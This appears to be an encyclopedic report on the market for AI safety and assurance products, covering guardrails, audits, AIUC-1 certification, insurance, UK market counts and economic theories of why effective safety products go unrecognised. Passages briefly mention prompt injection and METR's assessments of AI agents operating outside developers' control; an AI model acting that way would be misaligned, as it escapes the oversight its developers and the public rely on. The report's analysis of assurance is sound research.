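# The Market for AI Safety and Risk Mitigation Products and Services

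## What is sold to reduce AI risk, who buys it and who vouches for it

A *safety product* is any tool or service sold or offered to reduce, measure, certify or insure against the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Examples include tests, audits, certificates and insurance policies. Companies, non-profits and individual experts supply these products, mostly to *developers*, which build AI models, and *deployers*, which use those models in their own products or operations. Much of this trade is called *AI assurance*, which means measuring, checking and reporting whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated criteria. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024.

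Buyers in this market often cannot tell whether a product works. When a product fails, the people harmed are often not the buyers.

### What is on offer

The offerings fall into four groups: software, expert services, marks of quality and insurance.

Some of these products are software. A *guardrail* blocks unwanted inputs to an AI model or outputs from it, such as a request for another customer's address. Monitoring tools log what a system does and send an alert when it behaves unexpectedly. Other programs automate *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Detectors estimate whether a person or a machine made a text, picture or recording. Virtue AI's software, for example, tests AI systems and protects them while they run. The security vendor Fortinet bought the company in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's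 *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026).

Far more software is on sale for some jobs than for others. Zeltser and the security specialist Sounil Yu maintain a public catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems. Almost half protect the data passing through a running system, such as users' prompts and the documents a model looks up. Only nine help an organisation respond to an incident and only two help it recover. Zeltser says this is because response and recovery depend more on people than on technology.

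Expert services are evaluations, audits and advice. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for instance, sells Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes as independent verification that an AI system performs as intended. Audits vary a good deal between providers. DSIT reports that larger British providers tend to examine a system over its whole life and write tailored recommendations, while smaller ones more often offer a hands-off review of governance.

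Certificates, attestations and ratings are marks of quality that a seller can show to customers who lack the time or skill to check for themselves. A recent example is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Zeltser notes that it has more than 50 controls and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Since June 2026, companies on the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. A mark like this works as a *quality signal* only if it is harder for a poor seller to get than for a good one.

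Insurance shifts the cost of an accident to someone else but leaves the accident as likely as before. *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* (InsurTech Insights) reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers what its voice agents do when customers deploy them. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist argues that insurance can also make systems safer. Drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags, and Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI systems that pass the AIUC-1 audit could likewise get better terms. His argument holds only if passing the audit predicts losses as well as having an airbag does.

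### The sellers

AI developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK. They made up 225 of the 524 firms that DSIT counted, against 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance work in-house. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see how a model was made, which outsiders often cannot. But developers also have a stake in the result when they assess their own models, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups thought that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy.

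Start-ups and large security vendors compete for much of the software business, and the vendors keep buying the start-ups. Vendors have already bought more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalogue. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole pointed to Cisco's purchase of Astrix and 1Password's purchase of Apono. Care also expects tools that only detect prompt injection (text written to make a model disregard its instructions) to be absorbed into larger products, including the guardrails that model developers supply themselves. Model developers are also buying start-ups. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while hardware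 protects it.

Accounting and certification firms sell their reputations as well as their work. Schellman, an American accounting firm that specialises in IT compliance, was the first to audit against AIUC-1. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba have followed.

Some evaluators do not charge the companies they examine. The non-profit METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it discloses that it depends on significant free access to their models. People also move from non-profit evaluators to commercial firms. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani was previously METR's chief operating officer, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

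### The buyers and their reasons

BlueDot, which runs courses and an incubator for people entering AI safety, groups the business opportunities in AI safety by customer. Developers of the most advanced models might want tools to inspect a model's inner workings or run evaluations. Start-ups that build applications on those models need to catch misuse of their platforms. Large deployers want guardrails, monitoring and a way to catch false answers.

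DSIT's economic analysis found that most users of assurance seek it to protect their reputation and may not appreciate its other benefits. Much of the specialist firms' business comes from finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where similar checks were routine before AI. Regulation is also a growing motive, with British customers increasingly considering the EU's AI Act and New York's rules on bias audits when buying assurance.

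Governments buy expertise and sometimes pay for products that do not exist yet. The UK government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods aimed at highly capable AI. Insurers must estimate how likely a system is to cause a loss before they can price a policy. AIUC has its own standard for this, which it sells together with an audit and insurance.

### A bank buys a guardrail

As a typical example, suppose a bank wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. It rents a model from a developer. Its security staff worry that a user could prompt the chatbot to reveal another customer's details, or that it could confidently state the wrong fee, so they decide to buy a guardrail.

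A reseller may help with the shortlist. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, a reseller, told Alspach (2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*) that it is increasingly a priority to separate start-ups of lasting use from those with one narrow feature. Labels do not help much, since Zeltser describes products labelled "AI security" that use AI to guard ordinary networks. Zeltser also describes sellers presenting planned features as finished.

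Each seller on the shortlist makes a *safety claim*, a statement to buyers that a product is safe or reduces a risk by some amount. Suppose the winning seller claims that its guardrail blocks 99 per cent of attacks, based on a test it ran itself with attacks it chose. The seller may also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and will have paid the certifier for it. That standard covers how a company runs its AI work, so the certificate is not evidence of how many attacks the guardrail stops.

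The bank can do some checking of its own. Zeltser's buyer's guide recommends trying products in the buyer's own environment and asking which data leave the company and what happens to the application if the seller's service goes down. A trial of a few weeks will show the bank how much the guardrail slows the chatbot and how many legitimate questions it blocks, but will show much less about how the guardrail handles attacks that nobody tried.

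The bank pays the seller, which has paid the certifier. The bank's risk committee relies on their work, and its insurer and regulator may too. If an attack gets through and a customer's details leak, the bank will have to answer complaints and may have to pay compensation. The customer, who never saw the certificate and did not know there was a guardrail, has to deal with the fraud. Any part of the customer's loss that the bank does not reimburse is an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone who was not party to the sale.

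### Why the bank cannot simply judge for itself

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a *search good*, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an *experience good*, such as wine, by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

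That is one of two meanings now in use, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Organic food fits it, because shoppers know what they want but cannot taste whether they got it. In the other meaning, which Dulleck and colleagues prefer, buyers can observe the benefit but do not know what they needed. After a repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

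A guardrail has both problems. After a quiet year, the bank cannot easily tell whether the product stopped every attack, whether some got through unnoticed, or whether nobody attacked. The bank also doesn't know how much protection it needed, which leaves room for the abuses that *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes in repair shops: doing too little work, doing too much, and charging for work that nobody did. The paper cites the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. The closest equivalent for a guardrail is a log of blocked requests, which proves that the filter did something but doesn't list what it missed.

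The difficulty also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. A developer with its own red team is in a similar position, but most banks have to rely on someone else's check.

### Kinds of check, and who performs them

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Testing* determines one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure, and the result can be a number with no verdict. An *audit* gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal for auditing AI, goes further and holds that an effective external audit must reach an outcome that others can act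 on, such as pass or fail.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, a process, a company's management system or a person meets stated requirements. Buyers do well to ask which of these a certificate covers. *Accreditation* is a formal statement that the body doing the checking is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, a certifier may certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, may examine and accredit that certifier.

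According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme, so not every accreditor is a national body. Sensiba's accreditation to audit against AIUC-1 is part of AIUC's own scheme, and a buyer who trusts it is trusting AIUC. ISO/IEC also cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. The bank therefore needs a term in its contract if it wants its money back after a failure.

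The other distinction is who does the checking. A first party is the supplier, a second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both, in the summary by NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency. NIST lists government separately because of its role in enforcing regulation. Writers on AI policy often draw the lines elsewhere. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under EU law, counts any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party, the large accounting firms included. Applied to the bank's guardrail, the two usages part company over the auditor whom the seller pays:

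| Who checks the guardrail | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant under the seller's control | First party | Second party |
| The bank, or a tester it hires | Second party | Not covered |
| An independent firm that the seller pays | Third party | Second party |
| A university group with no contract | Third party | Third party |

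The disagreement is over whether an auditor paid by the company it audits is independent. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and an auditor can take a fee and still meet that definition. Critics doubt that the fee is harmless. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, notes that some people would not call an auditor "external" if the audited company pays it. It also points out that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits, though valuable, does not conventionally count as auditing. The ISO/IEC sense is more useful for reading certificates because certifiers use it. In this sense, a *third-party audit* is an examination against set criteria by a body that neither built nor bought what it examines. The term doesn't indicate who paid for the audit, so a buyer has to ask separately.

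### Everyday risks and severe ones

The bank was worried about leaks and false answers. These and bias are the everyday risks of AI, and a deployer has its own reasons to pay for protection against them, because it will hear from customers, newspapers and the regulator if something goes wrong. The severe risks are that people lose control of highly capable AI systems, or that someone uses such a system to do harm on a mass scale. A company has less reason of its own to pay for protection against these, because its purchase would do little to prevent such a disaster and most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

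Demand varies with that difference. The crowded part of Zeltser's catalogue is protecting prompts and other data in everyday use. The UK government judges that the market offers only weak incentives to invest in tools and services that address the risks of highly capable AI, and it argues for a public fund on that basis. BlueDot says more generally, "Markets are terrible at pricing safety," though it also urges its readers to start companies.

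Some products help with both sorts of risk. Software that stops an outsider from taking over a bank's AI agent may also help against more dangerous misuse, and a monitor that catches an agent exceeding its permissions is useful whether the agent handles refunds or a power grid. But work aimed specifically at the severe risks depends largely on donations. METR's *Why donate?* lists a donor-funded pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the leading developers might operate outside the developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Governments have a clearer reason than most customers to pay for such work, because the harm would fall on the public. The European AI Office already has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks, though the contract provides only a small part of METR's income.

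## Economic theory: why effective products may go unsold or unrecognised

Economists have several explanations for why good products fail to sell, and most of them apply to safety products. The explanations differ mainly in what they assume about who knows what. They call for different remedies, so it matters which one fits this market.

Suppose an effective safety product is worth 100 to its buyer and costs 60 to make, while an ineffective one is worth nothing and costs 10 to make. If buyers could tell the two apart, effective products would sell for between 60 and 100, buyer and seller would share a gain of 40, and nobody would make ineffective products.

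### Lemons

Suppose an effective product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply, while an ineffective one is worth nothing and costs 10. If only the sellers know which products work, buyers will pay no more than the average value. When half of the products are effective, that average is 50, so sellers of effective products lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers realise that the remaining products are ineffective and stop paying anything. The sellers of ineffective products then leave too, because they cannot recover their costs. Sellers of effective products stay only if at least 60 per cent of products are effective, since the average value is otherwise below their cost.

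Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this argument with used cars ("lemons" is American slang for bad cars). Owners learn how good their cars are by driving them, but buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and owners of good cars prefer to keep them. Economists now use *market for lemons* for any market in which buyers cannot see quality and poor products drive out good ones.

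In the paper's formal model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so a sale at any price in between would leave both better off. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, because the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of the price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

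Akerlof also explains why sellers have little reason to improve. A seller who improves quality raises the average for the whole group, so most of the reward goes to other sellers. In a market of 100 safety products, 70 of them effective and all selling at 70, a seller who makes an ineffective product effective spends 50 more per unit but raises the market price by only 1. Sellers of effective products earn 10 per sale, while sellers of ineffective ones earn 60. These higher profits attract more ineffective sellers, so a market that starts above the 60 per cent line may fall below it.

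Buyers lose money when they pay for useless products. Akerlof also counts the loss from honest sales that never take place, which in this example is 40 for every effective product that disappears from the market.

The model assumes that buyers know the average quality, which is reasonable for used cars, but buyers of AI guardrails have much less information. If 30 per cent of products work but buyers believe that 80 per cent do, they will pay up to 80 per cent of what a working product is worth to them, and sellers of ineffective products will do very well. A lemons market can grow for years under these conditions, instead of shrinking as it would if buyers judged quality realistically.

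In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) applied economic arguments of this kind to computer security, challenging the common view that security comes down to technical measures. In the essay *Do We Really Need a Security Industry?* (2007), Schneier described the many security products at a trade show as "some good, more lousy, many difficult even to describe". This is one expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what we would expect from the lemons argument.

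Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. If a seller must refund the price of 100 whenever its product turns out not to work, it loses the 10 it spent making each ineffective one. If a branded product disappoints customers, they can retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries the name. Guarantees and brands both require the buyer to find out eventually how good the product was. Licences and certificates do not, which is one reason a market like AI assurance relies on them so heavily.

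### Certificates as signals

A buyer who cannot see quality can look for something that tends to go with it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. The more productive applicants find education easier, so a unit of it costs them 0.5, compared with 1 for the less productive.

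Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would cost less productive applicants 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would gain in pay, so only the more productive applicants, who can get it for 0.75, do so. Employers then find that educated staff are more productive, even though education in this example has not made anyone more productive. Education works as a signal only because it costs the more productive applicants less.

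The same reasoning gives a test of whether a certificate can separate effective products from ineffective ones. Suppose certified safety products sell for 100 and uncertified ones sell for nothing. The seller of an effective product has 40 left after making it, so it will buy the certificate only if the price is at most 40. The seller of an ineffective product spends less on making it and has 90 left to spend on looking effective, so it will stay away only if getting the certificate costs it at least 90.

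Now suppose a certification mill sells the certificate to anyone for 5. Both kinds of seller buy it, so buyers learn nothing from it. If 70 per cent of products are effective, they all sell at 70. No seller can drop the certificate, because buyers would assume that a product without one is ineffective. The fee also makes the lemons problem worse, because sellers of effective products must now cover a cost of 65 and stay only if at least 65 per cent of products are effective. Spence describes the equivalent in hiring, where a job requirement can persist although it conveys no information.

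Raising the fee does not necessarily help. Suppose a certifier tests each product, every effective product passes, and sellers can retry without limit by paying the fee again. If an ineffective product passes one time in ten, a fee of 10 is enough, since its seller would expect to spend 100 to pass. If it passes half the time, the fee would have to be 45 to keep such sellers out, but effective sellers can pay no more than 40, so no fee separates the two. Buyers therefore need to know how often ineffective products pass the test and how many attempts the certifier allows.

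These costs are also per unit sold. A one-off fee that would deter a seller with ten customers would be trivial for one with ten thousand.

A certificate is also not better just because it costs more. In Spence's model, once the education requirement is high enough to separate the two groups, raising it further only wastes resources. If two certificates would each cost ineffective sellers at least 90, one that costs effective sellers 5 separates the two groups as well as one that costs effective sellers 35.

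### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Certifiers are businesses, and they decide how much of what they find to publish. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that, in the class of markets it studies, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard.

For example, suppose four sellers have already paid to make products worth 0, 40, 70 and 100 to buyers. If the certifier publishes exact scores and charges everyone the same fee, the most it can collect is 120, by setting a fee of 40 that the three sellers whose products have value will pay. At a higher fee, the seller whose product is worth 40 drops out, and the total falls.

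Suppose instead that the certifier announces only that these three products passed. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay the average, 70, for each. A seller without a pass would get nothing, so each of the three will pay up to 70 for a pass, and the certifier collects 210. The weakest seller pays this much because buyers take its product to be average. The strongest pays because it has no other way to show that its product is not worthless. Lizzeri finds that the certifier can keep a large share of the gains from trade even though it reveals so little.

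Real certifiers often behave like this, whatever their reasons. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that bodies awarding pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual consumption.

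Pass/fail certification also gives sellers less reason to exceed the passing standard. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) model sellers who choose the quality of their products. In their model, a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe it themselves.

Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, according to Lizzeri. A rival could win over the strongest seller by offering to publish that seller's exact score. But this only works if certifiers compete over what they reveal. The firms that audit against AIUC-1, for example, all work to AIUC's standard, so competition among them may lower the price of an audit without giving buyers more detail.

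### What a buyer can learn from experience

In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how good their recruits are and adjust the wages they offer to later applicants. A buyer of a credence good, as Darby and Karni defined it, gets no such feedback. A safety product can fall between these two cases, with the buyer gathering some evidence of its quality, but very slowly.

Suppose a bank thinks it as likely as not that its new guardrail works. Without an effective product, the bank has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident each year. With one, it has a 1 per cent chance. A year goes by without an incident. This was likely in either case: the probability was 0.95 if the product is useless and 0.99 if it works. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the probability that the product works is now:

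0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

One quiet year raises the bank's belief from 50 per cent to 51 per cent. Ten in a row raise it to about 60 per cent, and the bank would need 72 to be 95 per cent sure. If the bank notices only half of its incidents, ten quiet years raise its belief to just 55 per cent.

An incident provides far more information than a year without one. It lowers the bank's belief that the product works from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. But one in every hundred buyers of an effective product will have an incident in the first year and may well drop the product as a result.

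Pooling banks' records would make it much easier to tell whether a guardrail works. Among a thousand similar banks, about 10 would have an incident in a year with an effective guardrail, and about 50 with a useless one. A seller, insurer or regulator with all their records could tell the difference within a year, provided the banks noticed and reported their incidents. But banks that have leaked customers' data have an incentive not to report it.

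Expert services such as audits raise another problem, because the seller often decides how much work the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep such sellers honest, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Customers must be alike, and each must stay with the expert who diagnosed their needs. Customers must also be able to verify what work the expert did, or the expert must be liable for doing too little.

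When customers can verify the work, an expert's prices determine whether the expert has reason to recommend the right job. An expert who earns more on a thorough job than on a quick one will recommend the thorough job to everybody, and customers who know the expert's costs will expect this. Experts therefore attract customers by taking the same profit on both, which leaves them no reason to recommend the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that assuming customers know the costs is a very strong assumption. It is even stronger for AI audits, where a buyer may have little idea how many days of skilled work a proper examination takes.

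If customers can neither verify the work nor hold the expert liable, experts do the quick job and bill for the thorough one. Suppose a satisfactory audit is worth 100 to a buyer, a quick one costs 20, a thorough one costs 50, and finding out which is needed costs the buyer another 5. If 40 per cent of buyers need the thorough audit, a quick one satisfies the other 60 per cent and is worth 60 on average. Buyers keep paying, and 40 per cent of them get inadequate work. If 80 per cent need the thorough audit, a quick one is worth only 20 on average, less than the 25 it costs including the diagnosis. Buyers then don't buy an audit, although a thorough one would have been worth 100 to each of them and cost 55.

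When Dulleck and colleagues tested the two safeguards in the laboratory, liability mattered far more than verifiability. In their model, though, a customer can tell that a repair was inadequate because the car still does not run. A bank may never notice that its guardrail let an attack through, and even if it does, it has to show that the guardrail was at fault.

### When the sellers do not know either

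The lemons argument depends on sellers knowing how good their products are. Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that in computer security, neither buyers nor sellers know this.

The value of a security product is easy to write down. The expected loss without it is the cost of an incident multiplied by its probability. If the product reduces the cost by a share *S* and the probability by a share *s*, its benefit is:

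cost × probability × (*S* + *s* − *S* × *s*)

A bank might face a 5 per cent yearly chance of an incident that would cost it £1 million. A guardrail that cuts the chance to 1 per cent without changing the cost has an *s* of 0.8 and an *S* of 0, so it is worth £40,000 a year. Companies routinely make harder calculations, but according to Grigg, nobody has reliable values for *S* and *s*.

Grigg uses a burglar alarm to explain why. The owner can check that it sets, resets and beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. Even hiring a burglar to test the alarm would prove little, because the next one may try a different method. Attackers look for gaps in a defence and switch to methods that the standard tests leave out. A testing laboratory can establish that a kettle will not catch fire, since fire hazards do not change in response to the tests.

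The evidence that sellers don't know whether their products work is weaker, and Grigg himself calls it anecdotal. For example, sellers' contracts disclaim fitness for any particular purpose, but a seller who knew its product was poor would write the same disclaimer. The logical point is sounder: if buyers do not know whether a product works, it does not follow that sellers do.

When nobody knows what works, buyers copy each other. They settle on "best practices" that protect them from blame, whether or not they prevent attacks. Grigg quotes Anderson's remark that managers often buy from big-name suppliers so that they are less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. However, Anderson was describing managers who know that the product is second-rate, so avoiding blame can explain why even well-informed buyers copy each other.

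Survey evidence has not settled whether security is a market for lemons or a market for silver bullets. Grigg's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers cannot judge their own defences, but Grigg accepts that it does not help to decide between the two theories, because it provides no evidence about sellers.

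Trade can continue when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, as in a case in Akerlof's paper where both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. Suppose every safety product costs 35 to make, half of them work, and neither buyers nor sellers know which half. Buyers will pay up to 50, so all the sellers stay, and half of the money goes on products that do nothing. On Grigg's argument, we would therefore expect a busy market full of unproven products, whereas a lemons market with realistic buyers would dry up.

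AI safety products probably involve both problems. The maker of a guardrail knows whether an advertised feature exists yet and how the product performed against the attacks the maker tried, but neither the maker nor a bank buying the product knows how it will perform against attacks that nobody has invented. Penalties for lying can get sellers to disclose what they already know, but someone must pay for new tests to learn what nobody knows yet.

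### Why good sellers might simply publish their results

If sellers know the quality of their products, those with good products have a reason to prove it. Economists call this argument *unravelling*, and Asseyer and Weksler trace it to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981.

In the earlier example of four products worth 0, 40, 70 and 100, each sells for the average of 52.5 if nobody publishes anything. The seller of the best product therefore publishes its results and gets 100. The other three products are now worth about 37 on average, so the seller of the product worth 70 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, and the seller of the product worth 40 publishes as well. Only the worthless product is left, so buyers are correct to treat a failure to publish as a bad sign. On this view, a buyer only needs to ask for the results and refuse to buy from sellers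 who have none to show. It doesn't need a regulator, or even a certifier with high standards.

This is a serious objection to the lemons argument, but each step depends on a condition that may not hold. One condition is that sellers can prove quality cheaply. If proof costs 45 per unit sold, the best seller still publishes, because it keeps 55 after that cost, more than the 52.5 it would get by staying silent. The next seller would keep only 25, less than the 37 that products without published proof now fetch, so it stays silent. Buyers then cannot distinguish its product, worth 70, from a worthless one. Small sellers are the most likely to find proof too expensive, because they spread the cost of a test over fewer sales.

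Sellers must also know their own quality, which Grigg doubts, and be unable to fake the evidence. A claim to block 99 per cent of attacks does not meet the second condition if the seller chose the attacks. Buyers must notice when a seller withholds results, which is easier when every seller reports the same test. With dozens of benchmarks in use, each seller can publish only its best result without its silence about the others seeming unusual. If a certifier reports only that a product passed, the strongest seller has no more precise result to show.

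Even a company with a good security product has a reason not to publish a detailed account of which attacks succeeded, because attackers could use it.

Some sellers could get round this by inviting people to attack their products. *Economics of Information Security* describes Stuart Schechter's attempt to model the risk of attacks on computer systems. One obstacle was the difficulty of assessing how strong products are, and the paper suggests that a market for information about vulnerabilities might help. A guardrail maker could offer £50,000 to anyone who gets past its product. The offer is cheap for a seller whose product is hard to beat but ruinous for one whose product is easy to beat, so it meets Spence's condition for a signal. An unclaimed reward shows that nobody who wanted the money found a way in, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who stand to gain more than £50,000.

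### Protection that mostly benefits other people

Suppose all these information problems disappeared and every buyer could see exactly how well each product works. Some effective products would still go unsold.

The product worth 100 in the running example might be worth 30 to the bank and 70 to its customers. It costs 60. The bank will not buy it, although the total benefit far exceeds the cost, and no test or certificate would change that decision. The bank will buy only if its own share of the benefit is at least 60. Compensation claims and bad publicity raise that share.

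Externalities and poor information also compound each other. If a product costs 60 to supply and provides a benefit of 100 when it works, the bank will pay up to 75 when it gets the whole benefit but only 75 per cent of products work, or when every product works but it gets only 75 per cent of the benefit. If both are at 75 per cent, the bank will pay only 56, which is less than the product costs, so no sale takes place.

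Some protection is a *public good*, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. For example, a method for detecting that an AI system is escaping its developer's control might cost 60 to develop and be worth 15 to each of ten developers. The total benefit would be 150, but a developer that paid for the method alone would lose 45, so each has reason to wait for another to pay.

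These problems are worst for severe risks. A developer worth £1 billion might have systems with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £100 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100 million a year. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is £1 million a year. On purely financial grounds, it would pay no more than that each year for a product that removed the risk entirely. The other 99 per cent of the benefit would go to people who have no part in the decision.

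Buyers also learn little from experience when disasters are rare. Suppose a safety product cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 0.02 per cent. A buyer who is initially 50 per cent confident that the product works should be only 50.2 per cent confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Pooling records across companies adds little if one event would harm them all at once.

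Whether the market provides highly secure software depends on who bears the loss. Anderson's later textbook chapter *Economics* opens with the security engineer Earl Boebert's remark that society increasingly needs software shown to be highly secure, and that "market forces are never going to provide it". That is too strong, because laws that made companies pay for the harm they cause would raise what they are willing to spend on security, at least up to the value of their assets. Beyond that point, somebody else has to pay for the protection or require it.

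### What each theory predicts

The theories overlap, and several could hold at once. They do, however, lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Theory | What to expect if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lemons | Sellers know more than they tell buyers; costly, effective products struggle to charge more and leave | Effective products command higher prices without any outside proof |
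| Signalling | Certified products do better in independent tests, and poor ones rarely get certified | Nearly every applicant passes, and certified products do no better than others |
| A certifier's self-interest | A dominant certifier publishes a pass mark and keeps the scores | A dominant certifier chooses to publish full scores |
| Credence goods | Buyers keep renewing products that do not work; quality improves when sellers are liable | Buyers leave ineffective products on the strength of their own experience |
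| Silver bullets | Honest sellers are wrong about their own products; buyers flock to familiar names | Sellers' private forecasts match the results of new, independent tests |
| Voluntary disclosure | The best sellers publish comparable results, and silent sellers do worse in tests and on price | Strong sellers stay silent, or buyers pay silent sellers just as much |
| Externalities | Companies pay to avoid their own losses; spending on severe risks stays low even when tests improve | Companies spend heavily on protecting outsiders without pressure from law, customers or donors |

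The size of the market is poor evidence that its products work. It can grow rapidly because the products work or because buyers overrate them, and sellers may know no more than their customers. Sellers' willingness to back their claims with money is better evidence. A seller that knows its product works should be willing to pay if it fails, as long as both sides can recognise a failure. A seller that knows its product is poor will refuse, but so may one that does not know whether its product works.

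## Market counts and surveys: how large the trade is and what holds it back

The most careful count of companies selling AI assurance covers only the UK. DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the market's size and combined the results with an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior business leaders and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

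### The UK count

The 524 firms in the count employ an estimated 12,572 people in this work and generate about £1.01 billion of *gross value added* (GVA), which is the value of what they produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. GVA consists mostly of wages and profits, so it doesn't measure whether the firms' products reduced any risk.

DSIT counted as assurance both technical tools for assessing AI systems and the advice, training and procedures that help developers and deployers plan their checks. The 84 specialists, firms whose core business includes assurance, account for 16 per cent of the firms and about 36 per cent of the value added. The count excludes non-profits and universities because they do not sell commercially, but it includes companies that do assurance in-house, so some of the 524 may have no outside customers.

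The main report does not explain how Frontier found the firms, and leaves the full economic assessment to an annex. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), a related government study, shows one way to make such a count. The consultancy Perspective Economics used machine learning to analyse web content, then sorted companies into categories. A search like this finds firms that advertise a service, which can include firms that have hardly ever provided it, and that is a real possibility in this field. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why auditing lags in the global South, cites a 2022 survey in which only 37 per cent of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

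DSIT's figures also suggest that many of the 524 firms do very little assurance. Specialists and AI developers employ 96 per cent of the workforce. The other 215 firms therefore have about 500 workers between them, an average of two to three each.

Many of the firms may also be foreign. The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives the total of 524 but also says the same research found 161 UK-based assurance firms. It does not explain the difference. Most likely, the other 363 sell in the UK but have their headquarters abroad.

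DSIT takes the number of specialists as a sign of rapid growth, because an official study in 2023 found only 17. But Frontier's forecast, which extends the growth of the previous five years, implies that the market was growing by about 18 per cent a year. At that rate it would have grown by about 40 per cent in two years, while the count of specialists rose fivefold. Both figures could be right, since new firms can be small, but a more thorough search probably explains some of the increase.

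The figures are also getting old. Contracts Finder (2023), the UK's register of public contracts, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier for work on AI assurance between November 2023 and March 2024. This was probably the contract for this study. If so, the count describes the market more than a year before AIUC-1 existed.

### Two official forecasts for 2035

The UK government has published two very different forecasts of the British market in 2035: £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion, both in GVA.

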